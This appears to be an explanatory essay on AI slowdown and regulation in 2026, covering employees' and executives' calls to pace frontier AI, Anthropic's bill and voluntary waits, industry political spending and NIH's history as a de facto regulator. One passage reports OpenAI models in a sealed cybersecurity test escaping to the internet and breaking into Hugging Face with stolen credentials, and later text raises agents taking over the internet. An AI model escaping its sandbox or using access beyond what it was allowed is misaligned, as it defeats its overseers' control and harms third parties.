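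Some critics objected that the signatories did not know how to carry out a ban safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied in *AI 140* that the critics did not know how to build superintelligence safely either. He was right, but enforcement was still a serious unsolved problem, because a worldwide ban would require governments to monitor large data centres in many countries. Neither the leading companies nor their governments adopted the ban.

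### The employees' statement of 2026

The next statement came after several alarming months. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. In June the company reported that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code. Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

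On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that two models were taking a cybersecurity test in a sealed environment and were looking for the answers. They found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials and other weaknesses to get into Hugging Face's systems.

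A week later, more than a thousand employees of competing companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to pace "the frontier of automated AI development".

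The senior signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. Altman's name was not among the prominent signatures, but he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

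The 2026 employees' letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the first day's list, which included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. On that first day, 267 people signed anonymously. Signing was probably easiest at Anthropic, where the chief executive had also signed.

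The signatories were still a small minority of each company's staff. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The estimate is rough because it uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, and it includes many people who do no research. Mowshowitz adds that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known researchers signed.

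### An option, not a slowdown

The employees' statement does not ask anyone to slow down now, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The headline of ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) is wrong on this point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

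They started with the tools because, if the United States and China agreed to slow down, each would need to know whether the other was keeping its word. An inspector might have to work out whether a data centre was being used to train a new model or only to answer customers' questions. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wrote that pacing might never be necessary but that nobody could safely invent a way to do it in the middle of a crisis.

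The modest request also attracted more signatures. Mowshowitz praises the wording because people could sign without agreeing that the danger had already arrived. He thinks the drafters tried to appeal to the White House by mentioning the government's existing work on monitoring new models.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought they had conceded too much to get such broad support. He called the statement progress but wrote that it was "softpedaling" the danger and should have asked for the option to stop before automated research ran out of control. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse, he argued, nobody would begin by praising its benefits to commuters. Mowshowitz also preferred Soares's wording, but expected that the word "stop" would have driven many signatories away.

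### What the signatories believed

The comments some signatories added show how much they disagreed. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic wrote that building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them was "insane and suicidal". Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet, and an anonymous signatory at Meta thought people had exaggerated the models' hacking abilities.

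Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, expected pacing to be extremely difficult and thought a careless attempt could do more harm than good. He signed because he wanted any attempt to follow a plan.

The signers also disagreed about how much to trust governments. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement", because he opposed regulatory capture and was wary of what any government might do with such powerful technology. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines signed partly because he thought many existing slowdown proposals would leave a few people in control of AI, and he wanted someone to design a better proposal.

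Only 70 people had commented on the first day, and they probably held stronger views than those who signed without commenting. The statement is good evidence that more than a thousand insiders want the ability to slow down, but much weaker evidence about how many of them would use it.

### Why no company wants to slow down alone

The statement's argument relies on a collective action problem, in which each member of a group does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Axios compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example. Suppose two companies, A and B, must each choose between slowing down and racing. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them in profit and safety combined, with A's payoff first.

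| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A races | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

Both companies prefer slowing down together to racing together. But whatever B does, A does better by racing. It gets 8 instead of 6 if B slows down, and 4 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 4. Promising to slow down doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

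A law that fines any company 4 for racing would solve the problem. Each company would then do better by slowing down, getting 6 rather than 4 if the other also slowed down, and 1 rather than 0 if the other raced. Both would slow down, so neither would pay the fine.

The real situation may be easier than this. An AI disaster could also hurt the company that caused it, so racing alone might be worth only 5 to A. A would then slow down if it were sure that B was doing the same, and inspections might be enough without fines. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, seemed to be thinking of something like this when he wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in every laboratory, in China and the United States, know that the others want to slow down too. But coordination also requires company leaders to be worried enough to give up a chance of winning.

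The argument justifies asking for rules if rivals would quickly do whatever work one company gave up, and if that company supports rules that would bind it as well. Harvard's biologists faced something similar in 1977, when they had to wait while laboratories in California carried on. Companies also have a legal reason to involve the government, because an agreement between competitors to slow down could break antitrust law.

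Competition is a poor excuse for neglecting precautions that a company can take by itself. OpenAI did not need its rivals' cooperation to build a test environment that its models could not escape. It also paused some training after the break-in, so a company can evidently stop for a while without being ruined. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the level at which OpenAI's own policy requires it to stop development until it has better controls, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. If the experts were right, that requirement applied regardless of what its competitors were doing.

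Some signatories saw this too. Schulman wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. Mowshowitz thinks the companies spend so little on safety that each would benefit from spending more, even if the others didn't.

Competition with China can also be either a reason or an excuse. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which outranked one of Anthropic's models in a public comparison and cost about 40 per cent less. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that American chief executives were arguing at the time that they could not slow down in case China caught up. That is a good argument against the United States slowing down alone, but it is also an argument for trying to reach an agreement with China. Someone who uses it to oppose even trying to reach an agreement is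 no longer describing a collective action problem.

### The response in Washington

In September Amodei, Altman and Musk went further than the employees had and asked the industry to slow down. President Trump rejected this two days later, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc (2026), *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, writes that Trump and his allies dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving, while Congress remained divided and inactive. On 26 September Trump said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)).

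His government had just agreed to something a little closer to the employees' request. After a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping, the White House announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count.

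The following week Trump again rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). In November he and Xi agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

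None of this is an international effort to build tools for pacing. One could begin at the talks, but the two governments had plenty of reasons to hold them regardless of the employees' statement.

One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter had expected the statement to fail because it was aimed at the government. The reader argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 to get Altman reinstated. The signatories had far more power over their employers than over the president. But another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that public statements like this are very useful to policymakers because they give them cover to act.

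### How many researchers want limits?

Signature counts don't show how many people read a statement and disagreed with it, so surveys are better evidence of researchers' views. In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. It asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster progress. But 70 per cent wanted safety research to be prioritised more.

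In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of about a thousand AI experts in the United States, 56 per cent were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. But in a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about 70 per cent opposed a proposal to halt research on AI with human-level general abilities until people could fully control it.

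Support therefore seems to fall as the limit becomes stricter. A majority wanted more regulation, about a third wanted slower progress, and fewer wanted a halt. The samples differ, so the comparison is approximate. Most of the people AI Impacts contacted did not answer. All three surveys predate the events of 2026, which may have changed many minds.

### Researchers who object

Some prominent researchers think the statements exaggerate the danger. In April 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's main AI research team, argued against the six-month pause in an online discussion. They thought the systems of the time were far from human intelligence and that a pause would delay real benefits. LeCun was willing to regulate products but not research.

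The claim that dangerous systems are far away is much harder to defend after the break-in at Hugging Face. Commenting on the 2026 statement, Zhao, Meta's current chief scientist, wrote that AI was very close to exceeding the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. The break-in also weakens LeCun's distinction between products and research, since one of the two models involved was a research system that OpenAI never meant to release.

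Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object for a different reason. They argued in 2025 that society takes decades to adopt even powerful inventions, and so has time to adapt. They also warned that restricting AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power and make everyone more vulnerable if one of those developers failed. Drago and others who signed the 2026 statement share the worry about concentrated power. They differ from Narayanan and Kapoor mainly in how much time they expect society to have.

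Other critics want strict limits but think the statements address the wrong harms. The 2023 letter cited a paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and a fourth author on the dangers of large language models. The four replied within days that the letter ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose how they build their systems and making them responsible for the results. Such laws would have bound companies more firmly than a six-month pause, and the case for them did not depend on any prediction about superintelligence.

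They also thought that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in 2025 with experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation. The experiments did not test legislators, who have to choose which bills to work on.

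## AI companies that ask to be regulated

The employees' statement of July 2026 asked the US government only for tools it might one day need. A month earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked it for a regulator that could keep his own company's products off the market. He went further in September. Politico then published a bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to members of Congress, and the bill appalled many advocates of strict regulation. In November, Amodei went further again, and Anthropic also announced limits on its own work.

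### What Amodei asked for

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared advanced AI models to airliners, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. It called for rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified outsider would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and the government could block any model that posed unacceptable risks. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could worsen the other three risks.

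Anthropic had until then mostly supported laws that make companies publish their safety plans and report incidents, such as California's SB 53. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the most important risks. Claude Mythos's hacking ability had convinced him that serious risks had arrived.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) asked for slower progress as well as testing. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps. The first was "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly an employee's access who would check whether a company was keeping its safety promises, much as bank supervisors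 sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step at once. The other two steps, common limits for companies in democratic countries and an agreement with China, needed governments.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. It would have five main parts:

- risk assessments each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally;
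- mandatory testing by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block training and internal use as well as release;
- embedded evaluators at every frontier company;
- a wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors;
- capability thresholds that no model may cross without matching improvements in safety.

The wait is the most unusual of these. It targets the loop in which models help build better models, and would not by itself stop a company from selling the new model in the meantime. Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believed companies could build it safely.

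### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

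The company also announced a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) lists several other steps. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more, including some of its most senior people. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

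Some of these measures would make sense for a company that cared only about money. Better security protects Anthropic's profits as well as the public, because it makes the company's most valuable property, its model weights, harder to steal. The staff transfers and the pause in releases are harder to explain by profit, because they take skilled people off the work that wins customers and keep finished products from earning money. However, Amodei called the measures experiments, so Anthropic can end any of them when it likes.

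He described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before, and their price rose about 8 per cent on the morning of the announcement. This suggests that investors did not see the delay as a large sacrifice, though one morning's trading is poor evidence of what it will eventually cost.

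### Six weeks, or two to three days

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, modeled the effects of these measures. In its model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The estimate is so much smaller than six weeks because Anthropic is still doing research. Its staff can keep looking for better training methods with existing models, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. A late start may therefore lose the company customers without delaying dangerous AI by much. Amodei was describing the loss of customers and Lifland was estimating the delay to dangerous AI, so both could be right.

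The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it up, because it would recur with every new model. Suppose each new model lets a company do research 25% faster than the last one did. During the wait the company has to use the old model, so it takes 14 days to do what it could have done in about 11 with the new one, and loses nearly three days. Over ten models it loses four weeks. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose seven days each time and ten weeks in all.

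Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The legal version, a wait of 60 to 90 days, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates assume the wait applies to every small improvement in a model, and a company that applied it only to major releases would lose less time.

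*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are modest because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so their results do not independently confirm Lifland's. All of these figures are forecasts about a process that nobody has yet observed.

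Even so, they fall short of what Amodei said he wanted. In September he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would provide about four months of that extra time, and the voluntary wait about five weeks.

### From SB 1047 to the leaked bill

Anthropic's lobbying had been more cautious than the essays of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes. Anthropic offered to support the bill only if lawmakers amended it, including by greatly limiting the state's power to act before harm occurred. After they amended it, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the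 bill, and Newsom vetoed it.

In a footnote to the June essay, Amodei gave a reason for his mixed feelings. Anthropic had found that requirements in its own safety policy that turned out to matter very little could take up 95 per cent of the compliance work, while the policy left out some of the biggest risks. A company can correct its own policy much more easily than a legislature can correct a law. The argument is reasonable, and similar to the one biologists made against Congress in 1977, but it also suits any company that doesn't want a law yet.

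By October 2026 Anthropic was promoting its own federal bill. A spokesperson said it contained proposals the company had advocated since June and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress*, 2026). But the bill differed from what Amodei had asked for in June, and in November he asked for something different again.

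| | June essay | Leaked bill, October | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may test models | The government, or private bodies it authorises and inspects | Evaluators who certify themselves and register | The government, or outsiders it licenses |
| Who may block a model | The government, in light of the tests | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it | The government, through a defined administrative process |
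| State laws on frontier AI safety | Not discussed | Largely overridden | Free to go further in most areas |

Under the leaked bill, an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to make its own case to a federal court. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, and had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It also had to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

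Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the bill did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

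If a model has a 2 per cent chance, over several years, of helping someone kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 20,000, far above the bill's threshold of 50. But the developer's lawyers could argue that such an unlikely and distant harm is not imminent, and a judge might well agree. Although courts are good at settling disputes about past events, they are much less used to stopping a product because of an accident that may never occur.

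A good argument for involving a court is that an official who could block models at will might use that power to punish a company for criticising the president. In June Amodei asked for protection against political favouritism, and Hashim describes Anthropic as a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch". A court could prevent such abuse without reviewing the case from scratch, for example by giving some weight to the evaluators' findings and considering the risks on both sides.

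The rules for evaluators are harder to defend. AI companies could choose and pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators. In June Amodei had said that the government should authorise and inspect private evaluators.

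The federal override would have displaced laws such as SB 53, which Anthropic had helped to pass. The main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would displace much the same laws. But Anthropic's version would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would make it even harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

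Hashim says the bill has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated research. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

By the end of November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". He also opposed weakening people's existing right to sue AI companies for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage on lawsuits with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This is a real change from the leaked text, but it came after public criticism, and an essay commits the company to less than a bill would. A new draft that matched the essay would be much better evidence of what Anthropic wants.

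### Money for and against regulation

By September 2026 a small group of AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups ahead of that year's midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The donors backed different sides. The largest network, Leading the Future, gets much of its money from an OpenAI executive and from investors in the company. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who propose them. Meta set up its own political groups in 2025 to support friendly candidates in state elections.

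Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, part of a network that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on the Democratic congressional primary in which Alex Bores ran, according to figures from The Intercept reported in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill, lost but said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

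*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the groups changed tactics for the general election in response to hostility to AI in both parties. Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election by late October. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI groups backed then lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but that is too strong, because it was a good year for Democrats and many of these Republicans might have lost anyway.

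Anthropic's donation is some evidence that it wants regulation, since the easiest way to avoid new rules would have been to let Leading the Future win. The donation also gives the company more influence over what the rules will be. Legislators who owe their seats partly to Anthropic's money may find it harder to reject a bill the company supports.

### The White House accord

Amodei's November essay cites the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as a sign that the rest of the industry was moving closer to his position. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent outsider to check it again, and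 make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems.

Amodei wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps" to his embedded evaluators, but this overstates the similarity. An external auditor need not have an employee's access, and the accord neither required companies to slow down nor created new legal duties. It had a ceremony at the White House, but it is self-regulation. President Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves.

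The signatories disagreed with the government about what the accord meant. Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as the solution and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Until then, it may make such laws less likely, because voluntary programmes reduce demand for stricter rules most when every company has joined.

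It is also the clearest commitment that Google and Meta have made on these questions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI had endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours, but an endorsement commits a company to little. OpenAI also paused some of its training in July, though only after its models had broken into another company's systems. Its record is otherwise the most mixed of the four. Altman supported a slowdown while Brockman helped to pay for a campaign against state AI laws. Basu notes that on the day Brockman signed the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems.

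### Who would pay for the rules?

Sacks had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", which he said was hurting start-ups. A month later Yann LeCun, then at Meta, responded to an Anthropic report on AI-run cyberattacks by warning that people who wanted regulatory capture were trying to use regulation to eliminate open-source models, whose weights anyone can download. Both accusations depend on whom the rules would burden, which differs between the two.

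Testing and risk assessments cost large companies proportionally less. If a full set of tests costs $10 million, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, and 10 per cent for one with $100 million. But Amodei's rules would apply only to models near the frontier, and a small company that can spend $500 million on training a model can probably afford another $10 million for tests. Most start-ups build products on other companies' models and would pay nothing directly. Sacks's complaint would be stronger if Congress set the threshold too low, or left it unchanged while training became cheaper.

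LeCun has a better case about open models. A company that sells access to a model can withdraw it if a regulator objects, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Open developers would therefore have to satisfy the regulator before publishing, with no chance to correct a mistake later. Anthropic does not publish its weights, so it would avoid this burden and might gain customers from developers who faced it. But if an open model is dangerous, nobody can undo its release, which is also a good reason to test it more carefully first.

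A rule requiring embedded evaluators would require few changes at Anthropic, because it has already let them in. Anthropic is like a laboratory that campaigns for containment suites after building one. Its rivals would have to reorganise their security and let outsiders see their methods. The evaluators could still embarrass Anthropic, and the rule would do the most harm to whichever company had the most to hide.

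The power to block models could be very expensive for Anthropic. As a leading developer, it is likely to be among the first to build a model dangerous enough to block, and it has poor relations with the administration that would decide. The leaked bill would have removed much of that cost. In this case the company's proposals matched its interests, as its critics rightly noticed.

Whether a waiting period puts the leading company at a disadvantage depends on how Congress defines it. Suppose company A finishes a new model 90 days before company B finishes an equally good one, and the wait is 60 days. If both have to wait, A can start using its model for research on day 60 and B on day 150, so A keeps its 90-day lead. If the rule covers only models that are significantly better than any before them, B's model is exempt because it only matches A's. B can then start on day 90, and A's lead shrinks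 to 30 days. Amodei's wording, "significantly greater capabilities", could be read either way. Anthropic's voluntary wait is the kind that reduces a leader's advantage, since it applies to models that advance the frontier and binds no other company.

Capability thresholds would also stop the leading companies first, but would then favour those with large safety teams, and Anthropic has just enlarged its own. Finally, Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. These would mainly hurt Chinese developers and American chip makers, and would have almost no effect on Anthropic. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, was the main dissenter when other executives endorsed the September essay.

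The November proposals do not look much like an attempt to shut out smaller rivals. The heaviest burdens fall on the few leading companies, and a company seeking regulatory capture would be unlikely to insist that compliance give it no protection from lawsuits. The charge of trying to forestall stricter rules is more plausible, and it applies mainly to the leaked bill. States were preparing stricter laws that autumn. If a federal law had overridden them and given the Commerce Department no way to tighten its standards, only a new act of Congress could have strengthened the rules.

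### Too weak for the danger he describes

Other critics accept that the danger is real but think Amodei is asking for far too little. In September, the mathematician Olle Häggström compared the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, with Amodei proposing to slow to about 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), and he wants the driver to stop. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, rejects the premise that companies should be building it at any speed.

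The AI Futures Project has a more detailed alternative. Lifland supports Amodei's testing, evaluators and waiting period, and would make the wait longer. But he wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Development would resume only if those talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without letting China win. He would also rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research than rely on Amodei's capability thresholds, because judging whether a model is safe enough to cross a threshold is still largely guesswork.

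Amodei replies that a pause would hand the lead to authoritarian governments. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had already questioned this in August. Chinese companies learn from American models by training on their outputs, and may steal the models or the methods behind them. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. This weakens Amodei's objection but doesn't remove it, because Chinese companies also do their own research.

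Small steps have some value even if the danger is as great as Häggström thinks. No frontier company had tried this kind of waiting period before, and someone has to work out how to define one and check that researchers obey it. Lifland himself calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and useful practice. But the practice is worth much less if the company treats 14 days as enough, or if the dangerous models arrive before the longer waiting period becomes law.

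The main disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligent AI. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could make a great difference, while Lifland thinks the work needs many years. But Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Even the shorter delay he hopes for would use up that lead, unless export controls lengthened it or China agreed to slow down too.

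## Who paid, and how that shaped the outcome

Whoever funds research can enforce a limit by withholding money. A biologist who ignored NIH's rules in 1976 could lose a grant. Anthropic, by contrast, can drop its 14-day wait at any time, because the investors and customers who pay for its research never required one. Even when a funder does set a limit, both sides have a reason to keep it mild, since the researcher wants to get on with the experiment and the funder wants discoveries to show for its budget.

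Tumour virologists argued openly about the cost of safety in January 1973, at an earlier Asilomar meeting on the hazards of their work. Fredrickson quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned that this cost would "inevitably reduce the number of grants available". Black thought five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research would save. James Watson wouldn't accept the deaths. He said the National Cancer Institute, the part of NIH that paid for much of the work, had to "face up to paying for the costs of safety" or declare the viruses harmless.

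Suppose an agency has $10 million and each grant costs $200,000, so it can support 50 laboratories. If proper containment adds $50,000 to each grant, it can support only 40. Ten laboratories lose their funding, and the agency has a fifth fewer projects to show Congress. The agency can avoid this expense by declaring the viruses harmless, which costs it nothing unless somebody falls ill.

### How NIH became a regulator

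Congress never told NIH to regulate the safety of gene research. *The Republic of Science Grants*, a draft law article by Bloomfield, explains that the agency took on the job itself, using its money, data and prestige. In 2024 it had a budget of $48 billion, more than 80 per cent of it for grants. NIH only had to change the terms of its grants, while an ordinary regulator has to wait for a statute or go through a slow rulemaking procedure. It turned the Asilomar statement into detailed guidelines in 16 months. Congress then argued over its own bills for two years and passed none.

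NIH had already put conditions on its funding for experiments on people. In 1964 *Science* reported that NIH-funded researchers had injected elderly patients with cancer cells without their consent. Two years later the Surgeon General, who then oversaw NIH, accepted its director's proposal to have a committee of the investigator's colleagues review every study on people that the department funded. The Food and Drug Administration copied the system in 1971. By 1973 more than 600 of these committees were operating, and in 1974 Congress wrote the system into law.

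The boards still consist largely of researchers judging colleagues at their own institution, but they do affect research. In a RAND survey that Bloomfield cites, more than 70 per cent of NIH grant holders had changed their latest study on people in response to a board's review. Most of the changes were to consent forms and the like, and only 12 per cent affected the scientific design. But almost one in five researchers had abandoned or avoided a project because of the prospect of review.

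The July 2026 U.S. ban on dangerous gain-of-function research makes harsher use of the government's power over grants. Every recipient must confirm that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who obtains money by a false statement.

Even a small chance of losing federal money is a strong deterrent. Suppose a university receives $200 million a year for life science research and could lose five years of it. A 1 per cent chance of that penalty is an expected loss of $10 million, more than almost any single experiment is worth to the university. But such a large penalty would also stop the work of hundreds of people who had done nothing wrong, so an agency that wants their discoveries will hesitate to impose it. The investigations of a forbidden 1977 insulin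 experiment in San Francisco ended without any penalty.

Funders' power also doesn't explain everything that went well in the 1970s. Grace thinks the cooperation of funding bodies was plausibly quite important, but notes that scientists kept to the 1974 moratorium before any American funder enforced it. Companies, which received no grants, followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities did. Some even asked NIH to approve experiments they didn't have to submit. NIH had more expertise in molecular biology than any other part of the government, and its approval would be useful to them if anything went wrong.

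### Why the rules stayed mild

Scientists ran NIH, and they mostly shared the outlook of the people they were regulating. DeWitt Stetten, who chaired the committee that wrote the recombinant DNA guidelines, told the Asilomar conference that "the fewer regulations we have to live by the better off we are". Fredrickson, NIH's director, called biologists his "scientific constituents" in his memoir and acknowledged that the agency had resisted attempts to regulate genetic engineering by law.

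The NIH guidelines turned out stricter than the Asilomar statement. Bloomfield's account suggests that pressure from Congress was one reason. Stetten set up a subcommittee to write a more cautious version partly because he saw "a very distinct implied threat" that Congress would interfere. NIH could impose rules quickly because it controlled the funding, but some of the pressure to make them strict came from politicians who did not depend on the research.

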